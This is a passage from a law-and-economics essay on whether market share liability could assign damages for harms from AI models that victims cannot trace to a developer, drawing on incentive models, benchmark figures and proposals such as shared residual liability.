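Judge William Dreier came close to adopting this approach in *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a New Jersey case about a childhood vaccine that a couple blamed for their daughter's brain damage. Eli Lilly said that its version caused fewer severe reactions than its competitors' and that it could quantify the difference. Dreier proposed to start from market shares and reduce Lilly's accordingly. New Jersey's highest court reversed the decision in 1989. It wanted to protect the vaccine supply, but it also objected that the products were not equally dangerous, even though Dreier had proposed to adjust for that difference.

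A court could sometimes measure market share without sales figures. American authorities trace more than 200,000 guns a year at the request of police. Rifles and shotguns make up over half of the guns sold but less than a quarter of those traced. Rostron would divide liability for guns that police never recover according to each maker's share of traced guns. Boston proposed this in a lawsuit against gun manufacturers, and the judge rejected it in two paragraphs, mainly because no court had defined market share that way.

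Draft commentary from the American Law Institute called risk adjustment attractive in theory but too expensive to administer. Rostron replies that estimated shares will contain errors, but refusing all recovery is an error whenever the plaintiff has proved that one of the defendants wrongfully injured her. This argument is persuasive when the estimates are tolerably accurate, but it does not help a court decide how inaccurate an estimate can be before it is worse than having no estimate.

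Another limit of the theory matters more for AI. It can handle products that are defective to different degrees, but not a mixture of defective and acceptable ones. Courts generally require proof that every company that might have caused the injury acted wrongfully. Rostron observes that if the Shackils had failed to prove that Lilly's vaccine was defective, all the manufacturers should have escaped liability, because the injury might have come from a product that nobody was at fault for selling. The more widely AI models differ in safety, the more likely one of them is to meet the legal standard and defeat the claim against the other developers.

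### How alike AI models are

Lior's claim that AI companies' models are similar is true in some respects. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched about 33% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

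Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and collected 50 responses from each. Most of the 1,250 responses compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Someone who found one of these sentences online would have little chance of identifying the model that wrote it.

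These results help a plaintiff show that she cannot identify the developer, and perhaps that several models share a defect, but they do not show that the models are equally dangerous. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, even though one is wrong four times as often.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has found large differences of this kind. Its AA-Omniscience test uses factual questions to measure how often a model guesses, instead of declining to answer, when it cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

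These figures measure one kind of error, not injuries or the overall rate of false answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives false answers to 5% of all questions. A model that answers only 50% correctly but guesses on 11% of the rest gives false answers to 5.5%, even though its guessing rate is much lower. Still, models whose guessing rates differ this much probably also differ in how likely they are to defame someone or give harmful medical advice. Developers also sell several models at once, so a court would need a risk estimate for each model, not just for each company.

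### What counts as a share of the AI market

A DES company's market share was hard to reconstruct, but the unit to count, the milligram, was clear. AI has no equivalent unit, so a developer's share depends heavily on the measure used.

Market share could be measured by business spending. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The order was very different among the general public. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, far more than Claude had, and most of them paid nothing. A share based on revenue would largely leave out these nonpaying users, although a free answer can do as much harm as a paid one.

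Developers also count tokens, the fragments of words that models take in and produce. In October 2025 Google reported processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, while OpenAI reported 6 billion a minute through its service for software developers, or about 260 trillion a month. Google's total is five times as large partly because it includes products such as search, while OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT. Even a consistent count would be a poor measure of risk, because a model that works through a problem at length may use thousands of tokens to give one answer where another model uses fifty.

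Downloads are another possible measure of market share. Anthropic's share of downloads was zero in 2025 because it did not offer Claude's weights to the public. For open-weight models, downloads are often the only figure available, but they are weak evidence of use. One company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test may download the same file every time it runs. The developer earns nothing from most of these copies, so its revenue doesn't show how much the model is used either.

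Modified versions make market share even harder to measure. If someone removes an image model's safeguards and republishes it, the new version may have a small fraction of the original's downloads but produce most of the abusive images. A court would need to estimate each version's use and risk separately, and decide which versions the original developer is liable for.

Market share also depends on the date at which it is measured. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Developers release several versions of their models a year, so sales and risk can both change within months. The date a deepfake appeared online is only the latest date someone could have made it. If it came from an open-weight model, the user may have downloaded that model years earlier. The period of uncertainty is much shorter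 than the century in *Skipworth*, but AI models change much faster than lead pigment did.

Finally, a court would have to choose the level of the supply chain at which to measure market share. Many businesses sell services built on another company's model, and Air Canada's chatbot may also have been built on one. Exxon was both a refiner and a supplier, and Dalianis accepted its share at either level as a measure of its responsibility. If a court counted the same AI output once for the developer and again for the company that sold the service, the shares would add up to more than 100%.

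### Whether existing tests could supply the weights

General evaluations of AI models could not supply the risk figures in Rostron's formula. A test of factual knowledge does not measure how often a model will produce a sexual image of a real person. Laboratory results also depend on settings that customers may not use, such as how long the model works on each question, and on whether the test includes the filters a company adds to its public service.

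A test designed for one injury would be more useful. Suppose a woman finds a sexual deepfake of herself that must have come from one of two image generators. Tool X makes 90% of all AI images and refuses 99% of requests for sexual images of real people. Tool Y makes the other 10% and refuses only 20% of such requests. If users of both tools make these requests equally often, multiplying each tool's market share by the share of requests it fulfills gives 90 × 1% = 0.9 for X and 10 × 80% = 8 for Y. Y is therefore responsible for about 90% of the deepfakes, but ordinary market shares would make X liable for 90% of the damages.

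An expert could run this test by sending the same requests to both tools, if the versions in use at the time were still available. Finding out how many people had made such requests would be harder. People who want abusive images will tend to choose the tool that produces them, so Y's real share is probably higher than 90%. The companies' records could show the real share, but records that complete might also identify the person who made the image. X might also persuade the court that refusing 99% of abusive requests is reasonable care. The woman could not then use the group theory against either company. She would have to sue Y alone and argue that it was more likely than not the source, which is true on these figures.

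A court could also estimate shares using Rostron's method for guns. If investigators had traced several hundred deepfakes to particular tools, the court could use each tool's share of those to estimate its share of the untraced ones. But some developers' images are easier to trace than others'. Suppose a tool with logs and watermarks and an open-weight model each produce 1,000 abusive images, and investigators can trace 80% of the first tool's images but only 10% of the second's. The first tool accounts for 800 of the 900 traced images, or 89%, but only 200 of the 1,100 untraced ones, or 18%. Dividing liability for the untraced images by the traced shares would charge the first tool's developer nearly five times too much. A court could correct for this only if it knew what fraction of each tool's images cannot be traced.

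Risk weighting is therefore plausible when a case involves a narrow group of hosted tools, a specific injury and a known date, and the companies disclose their usage. It is much less plausible for false statements by language models in general, because the uses are too varied for one test to represent. For open-weight models that unknown users have altered and run privately, nobody knows how many uses there are or how risky each one is.

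## What the rule does to developers' incentives

Justice Mosk thought that liability would give companies a reason to make safer products. Under market share liability, the strength of that reason depends on how much less a company pays in damages when it prevents an injury. In *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1983), Steven Shavell showed that companies have ideal incentives when each pays damages in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm.

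### Paying in proportion to probability

Courts ordinarily make a defendant pay in full if it probably caused the harm and pay nothing otherwise. Suppose one firm creates a 30% chance of a $1,000 accident and another creates a 10% chance. Two thirds of the first firm's accidents and half of the second's are untraceable. The first firm is 80% likely to have caused any untraceable accident, so it pays for all of them. It expects to pay $350 for $300 of expected harm, and the second firm expects to pay $50 for $100 of expected harm. The first may therefore give up an activity that does more good than harm, and the second may keep one that does more harm than good. If the firms instead split each untraceable loss 80/20, their expected payments are $300 and $100, equal to the expected harm each causes.

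The ordinary rule does worse when the firms are alike. If two firms each create a 10% risk and half of each firm's accidents are untraceable, neither firm is more likely than the other to have caused an untraceable accident, so both escape liability for those accidents. Each pays $50 for $100 of harm. Both gain from the uncertainty about who caused the harm, as would several AI developers of similar size whose outputs nobody could tell apart. Proportional liability removes that gain because the firms' payments add up to the whole loss.

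Shavell assumes that each accident has exactly one cause, that firms care only about expected profits, and that courts know each firm's probability of having caused the harm. His result holds in full under strict liability, where firms are liable for harm they cause even if they were not careless. He left legal costs out of the model but expected proportional liability to raise them, because more victims would sue, they would sue more defendants, and the parties would have to argue over exact probabilities.

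Shavell wrote that market shares approximated the probability of causation in the DES cases. But that approximation fails when one company becomes safer. In one of his examples, precautions reduce a firm's probability of having caused an untraceable accident from 20% to about 17%, so its share of the damages falls, but its market share would stay the same. This mattered little for DES because no company could make its own version much safer, whereas AI developers can change how dangerous their models are.

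### Who benefits when a developer becomes safer

Let *H* be the total harm done by an industry and *s* one firm's market share. Under market share liability, the firm pays *s* × *H*. If it prevents $1 of harm, its own liability falls by only *s* dollars, and its competitors save the rest.

Under ordinary strict liability, a firm also saves less than the full amount of the harm it prevents, because some victims never find out who harmed them. If a victim identifies the responsible firm with probability *p*, preventing $1 of harm saves the firm *p* dollars on average. Strict liability therefore deters a firm at least as well as market share liability when *p* is at least *s*.

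Suppose developers A, B and C have 50 million, 30 million and 20 million uses a year. A's and B's models each cause two injuries per million uses, while C's causes twelve. Each injury costs the victim $10,000, so A causes $1.0 million of harm a year, B $0.6 million and C $2.4 million, for a total of $4.0 million. C could halve its injury rate, which would prevent $1.2 million of harm a year.

| Rule | C pays at its current injury rate | C saves by halving the rate | Victims recover at the current rate |
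|---|---|---|---|
| Market share liability | $0.80m | $0.24m | $4.0m |
| Strict liability, *p* = 30% | $0.72m | $0.36m | $1.2m |
| Risk-weighted shares | $2.40m | $1.20m | $4.0m |

If the safety work costs $0.3 million a year, it is clearly worth doing, but C would lose money on it under market share liability. Under strict liability, C would do the work even though 70% of its victims can't identify it, but those victims would receive no compensation.

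The comparison reverses for A because its 50% market share is larger than the identification probability. If A prevented $0.5 million of harm, it would save $0.25 million under market share liability and $0.15 million under strict liability. Market share liability therefore gives especially small developers a weak incentive to prevent harm, including one with an unusually dangerous model.

The rule also distorts how much people use each model. It charges every developer for the industry's average harm per use, which here is four cents. A's and B's models do two cents of harm per use, and C's does twelve. If developers pass these charges on to customers, the safer models become too expensive and C's too cheap.

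Rostron's risk-weighted shares correct both problems, as long as the weights are up to date. C caused 60% of the harm at its old injury rate. If C halved that rate and a court still charged it 60%, C would save $0.72 million instead of $1.2 million. A court relying on last year's safety tests would therefore weaken the incentive to make this year's model safer.

### Mungan's lottery

In *Market Share Liability versus (Random) Strict Liability* (2024), Murat Mungan, a law professor at Texas A&M University, turned the comparison between *s* and *p* into a fuller model. Firms in the model choose both how much to produce and how much to spend on safety, and their products may injure third parties. The firms are in Cournot competition, which means each chooses its output and the price depends on the total. Such firms tend to produce too little, since a smaller supply keeps the price up. The focus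 on third parties suits the AI cases where the responsible developer is hardest to identify. Third parties also can't reward a safer developer by buying from it.

Mungan finds that strict liability gives firms no worse incentives for safety than market share liability, as long as the injuring firm's chance of being held liable is at least its market share. He also finds that market share liability reduces output more, because the damages a firm pays rise more steeply with its sales. Under these conditions, strict liability is better for society unless it leads firms to produce too much.

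That exception may matter for AI because many people use AI models without paying, and a developer that gives its product away to attract users isn't obviously restricting supply. If developers already encourage too much risky use, a rule that makes each use more expensive has an advantage that it lacks in Mungan's main case.

His alternative is a lottery that picks one firm in the market at random and holds it liable. With three identical firms, each has a one-in-three chance of paying, so preventing $1 of harm saves a firm 33 cents on average, the same as under market share liability. But the lottery discourages production less, because an additional use that does three cents of expected harm adds three cents to a firm's expected bill under market share liability and only one cent under the lottery.

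If overproduction is a concern, Mungan would combine the lottery with damages larger than the victim's loss. If damages were tripled in this example, each firm would save a full dollar for every dollar of harm it prevented and pay the full three cents for each additional use. But each firm would then expect to pay for the whole industry's harm, and some might leave the market.

The lottery is useful mainly as a test of market share liability, since courts seem unlikely to adopt it. The Supreme Court of California refused joint and several liability in *Brown* because a company might have to pay far more than its share. Under the lottery, a developer with a fifth of the market would sometimes pay five times its share only because a court had drawn its name.

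Mungan also considers strict liability with weak proof requirements, which would be easier for a court to defend. A victim might win by showing that one developer was the most likely source, even if the probability was only 45%. That would raise the identification probability, but, as in Shavell's first example, the firm that usually looks most suspicious would pay for other firms' accidents as well as its own, and the others would pay too little.

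### Using both rules together

George Priest of Yale Law School makes a more general criticism in *The Deep Contradiction Between Product Liability and Market Share Liability*, which he presented in Chicago in August 2024, according to the programme of the Law & Economics Center's *Market Share Liability Research Roundtable* (2024). He argues that product liability and market share liability divide the cost of injuries so differently that they almost contradict each other. Product liability is meant to make each company bear the costs of its own products. Priest doubts that market share liability can contribute to this aim, and thinks it can complement product liability only in very narrow circumstances, if at all.

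The example of the three developers partly supports him. C would pay twelve cents a use under product liability with perfect identification, but pays only four under market share liability. However, a victim who can't identify the developer can't use product liability, so in her case C would realistically pay nothing without market share liability.

Mungan's comparison has a similar limit, because it treats the two rules as alternatives. Courts that accept market share liability use it only for victims who cannot identify the maker, and let the others sue in the ordinary way. A firm that prevents $1 of harm then saves $1 in the fraction *p* of cases where victims would have identified it, and *s* dollars in the rest:

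**average saving = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *s***

This is more than *p* unless identification is already certain. For C it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 cents on the dollar. Halving its injury rate would save C $528,000, compared with $360,000 under strict liability alone. Victims would recover the full $4.0 million. Market share liability therefore weakens safety incentives if it replaces strict liability that works reasonably well, but strengthens them if it covers only the harms that strict liability leaves uncompensated.

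But if victims stopped looking for the responsible developer because market share liability was easier, *p* would fall and C would save less. At *p* = 0, C would again save only 20 cents on the dollar. Courts would therefore have a reason to require plaintiffs to make a serious attempt at identification first. Even then, the other developers would pay for C's untraceable injuries. A's expected bill under the combined rules is $1.7 million, although it causes only $1.0 million of harm.

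### Proof of carelessness

In the examples so far, developers pay for every injury their models cause. If a victim must also prove carelessness, a developer can avoid liability by being careful enough. Suppose a court would consider C careless at twelve injuries per million uses but not at six. By spending $0.3 million on safety, C would avoid paying its entire $0.8 million share, not just $0.24 million of it. Shavell found that this all-or-nothing effect gives firms a strong incentive to take care, even when they avoid responsibility for some of their accidents. The incentive fails when a firm avoids responsibility too often. In one of his examples, $18 of precautions would prevent $20 of expected harm, but because half of the accidents are untraceable, a careless firm expects to pay only $15 in damages. The precautions would cost more than that, so the firm doesn't take them.

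American product liability usually requires proof that the product was defective. When the alleged defect is in the design, courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, so the effect is similar.

The requirement also undermines the group claim. A and B cause two injuries per million and C causes six, so A and B would probably meet any standard that C could meet. The claim generally fails against every possible source if even one of them was careful. C would then owe nothing to victims who could not identify it, however dangerous its model was, because its competitors had good safety records.

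A court could avoid this by making C pay its share whenever C was careless and leaving victims to bear the shares of the careful developers. That would restore C's reason to improve, but with ordinary market shares, victims would recover only 20% of their losses from a developer that caused 60% of them.

Another weakness of negligence rules is that a careful firm doesn't pay for the harm it still causes. In a case from Shavell's model where everyone knows the cause of the harm, a firm that spends $10 on precautions may still cause $280 of expected harm. Because it owes nothing for that harm, it goes ahead whenever its benefits exceed $10. Likewise, a careful AI developer that doubled the use of its model would double the remaining injuries without owing any damages.

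### Collusion and cooperation

Dividing liability among competitors might also affect whether they compete. *Market collusion with joint harm and liability sharing* (Baumann, Charreire and Cosnita-Langlais, 2019) models identical firms that share strict liability for the industry's harm equally, by market share or by a mixture of the two. The firms can collude to keep output low and prices high. If one sells more than agreed, the others punish it by competing normally from then on. Collusion lasts if the firms value future profits enough to forgo the immediate gain from cheating.

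When harm rises in proportion to output, how the firms divide liability doesn't affect whether the cartel survives. Dividing it by market share makes cheating less profitable, because a firm that sells more pays more, but it also makes the punishment for cheating milder, and the two effects cancel exactly. With three firms, the cartel holds if each values a dollar of next period's profit at 57 cents or more today.

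The result changes when harm is cumulative, as with a pollutant that becomes more dangerous per unit as it builds up. Equal shares then make normal competition especially costly, because every firm pays for the others' expansion, so firms gain more from forming a cartel. With three firms and harm in the middle of the range the model allows, a cartel can last if its members value next period's dollar at 54 cents or more under equal shares, compared with 57 cents under market shares, so market share liability makes collusion slightly harder. Most of the AI injuries that market share liability could cover, such as a false accusation or a deepfake, are closer to the proportional case because each has its own victim.

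Baumann and colleagues leave safety spending out of their model. Charreire and Langlais (2017) include it in *Compensation of third party victims, and liability sharing rules in oligopolistic markets*, assuming that harm is cumulative and that precautions cost the same whatever a firm's output. When firms are identical, dividing liability by market share leads to lower output and less safety spending than dividing it equally, because precautions are worth less when a firm produces less. Victims could be better or worse off overall. Neither rule produces the best levels of output and safety, partly because each firm considers only its own fraction of the benefit from being careful, as C illustrates. According to Baumann and colleagues, Daughety and Reinganum showed in 2014 that a modified market share rule could induce the best level of care for any given output, so not every rule that uses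 sales has this defect.

When C halves its injury rate, A saves $0.6 million and B saves $0.36 million, but C ignores these benefits. A and B would gain by sharing safety techniques with C, or even by paying for the $0.3 million of work themselves. About 200 drug companies could hardly have organised such a deal, but a handful of AI developers might. Antitrust authorities would want to know whether talks between competitors were really about safety.

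### Friedman's shared residual liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes creating this mutual interest deliberately. If a catastrophe's damages exceeded what the responsible developer could pay, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the excess, much as insurers in many American states contribute to funds that pay an insolvent insurer's customers. Friedman expects the companies to monitor one another, agree on audits and share tools for controlling AI systems. He suggests that the law include an explicit antitrust exemption for such agreements.

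Friedman's proposal is meant for victims who know which developer harmed them but cannot collect full damages because the developer has too little money. Market share liability addresses the opposite problem, as in Sindell, where several companies could pay but the plaintiff could not show which one had harmed her. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held any developer liable, so it would not help someone who cannot show whose model harmed her.

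If one of several possible makers is insolvent, requiring the others to cover its share would inflate their own shares, which the Supreme Court of California rejected in *Brown*. Friedman considers this extra exposure useful because it gives companies a reason to restrain their competitors. That argument works only if the company that might become insolvent is still in business and open to pressure.

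One objection is that developers will take more risks if other companies pay for their disasters. Friedman's main remedy is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first. He also considers having the others contribute before that point, in case bankruptcy would interrupt valuable safety work. The responsible company would then repay them over time.

One proposal would set each company's contribution according to its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These factors measure a developer's size more than its care, so a company that added better safeguards without shrinking would owe the same share. To reward such improvements, the formula would need to include some measure of actual safety.

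### Liability along the supply chain

The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses cases where the victim knows which model harmed her but several businesses contributed to the harm. If a defective model causes harm, its developer, its distributors and the business that deployed it would be jointly and severally liable, provided that each one's conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause. Courts would set the contributions the businesses owe one another according to their part in the harm and the defect, their access to information about the risks, and how close their actions were to the injury.

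A customer injured by an airline's chatbot could therefore sue the airline or the model's developer for the full amount. The bill would not let her sue the developer's competitors, because the shared liability extends only to businesses that handled that model.

Parts of the bill would still help with identification. A developer that blamed someone else's alteration of its model would have to prove that the alteration was substantial and that it caused the harm. Alterations that the developer should have expected its release to make possible would not count. This would help victims of altered open-weight models once they knew which original model was involved. Developers would also have to keep records, including logs of model behaviour, for at least six years. If they failed to produce them, a court could assume that the model was defective, but not whose model it was. If better records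 raised the identification probability from 30% to 80%, halving C's injury rate would save it $0.96 million under ordinary strict liability, four times as much as under market share liability.

Making developers liable doesn't guarantee that they will spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that charges other businesses for access to its AI. Liability gives the developer a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also raises costs, which can reduce investment. In one version, the developer passes its liability on through higher fees, and safety spending stays the same. The model bill would void contracts that require customers to reimburse a developer for its liability, but it would not stop the developer from raising its prices.

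Dividing the final cost along the chain is also difficult when one company supplied the training data, another trained the model, a third modified it and a fourth deployed it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by how far each party's intentions shaped the harmful output, with a pooled fund to supplement ordinary lawsuits. It cites the American vaccine injury fund, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund could compensate people who cannot identify the developer responsible, but its effect on safety would depend on who financed it. If developers paid a flat charge per use that covered the industry's total harm, C would again save only 20 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented.
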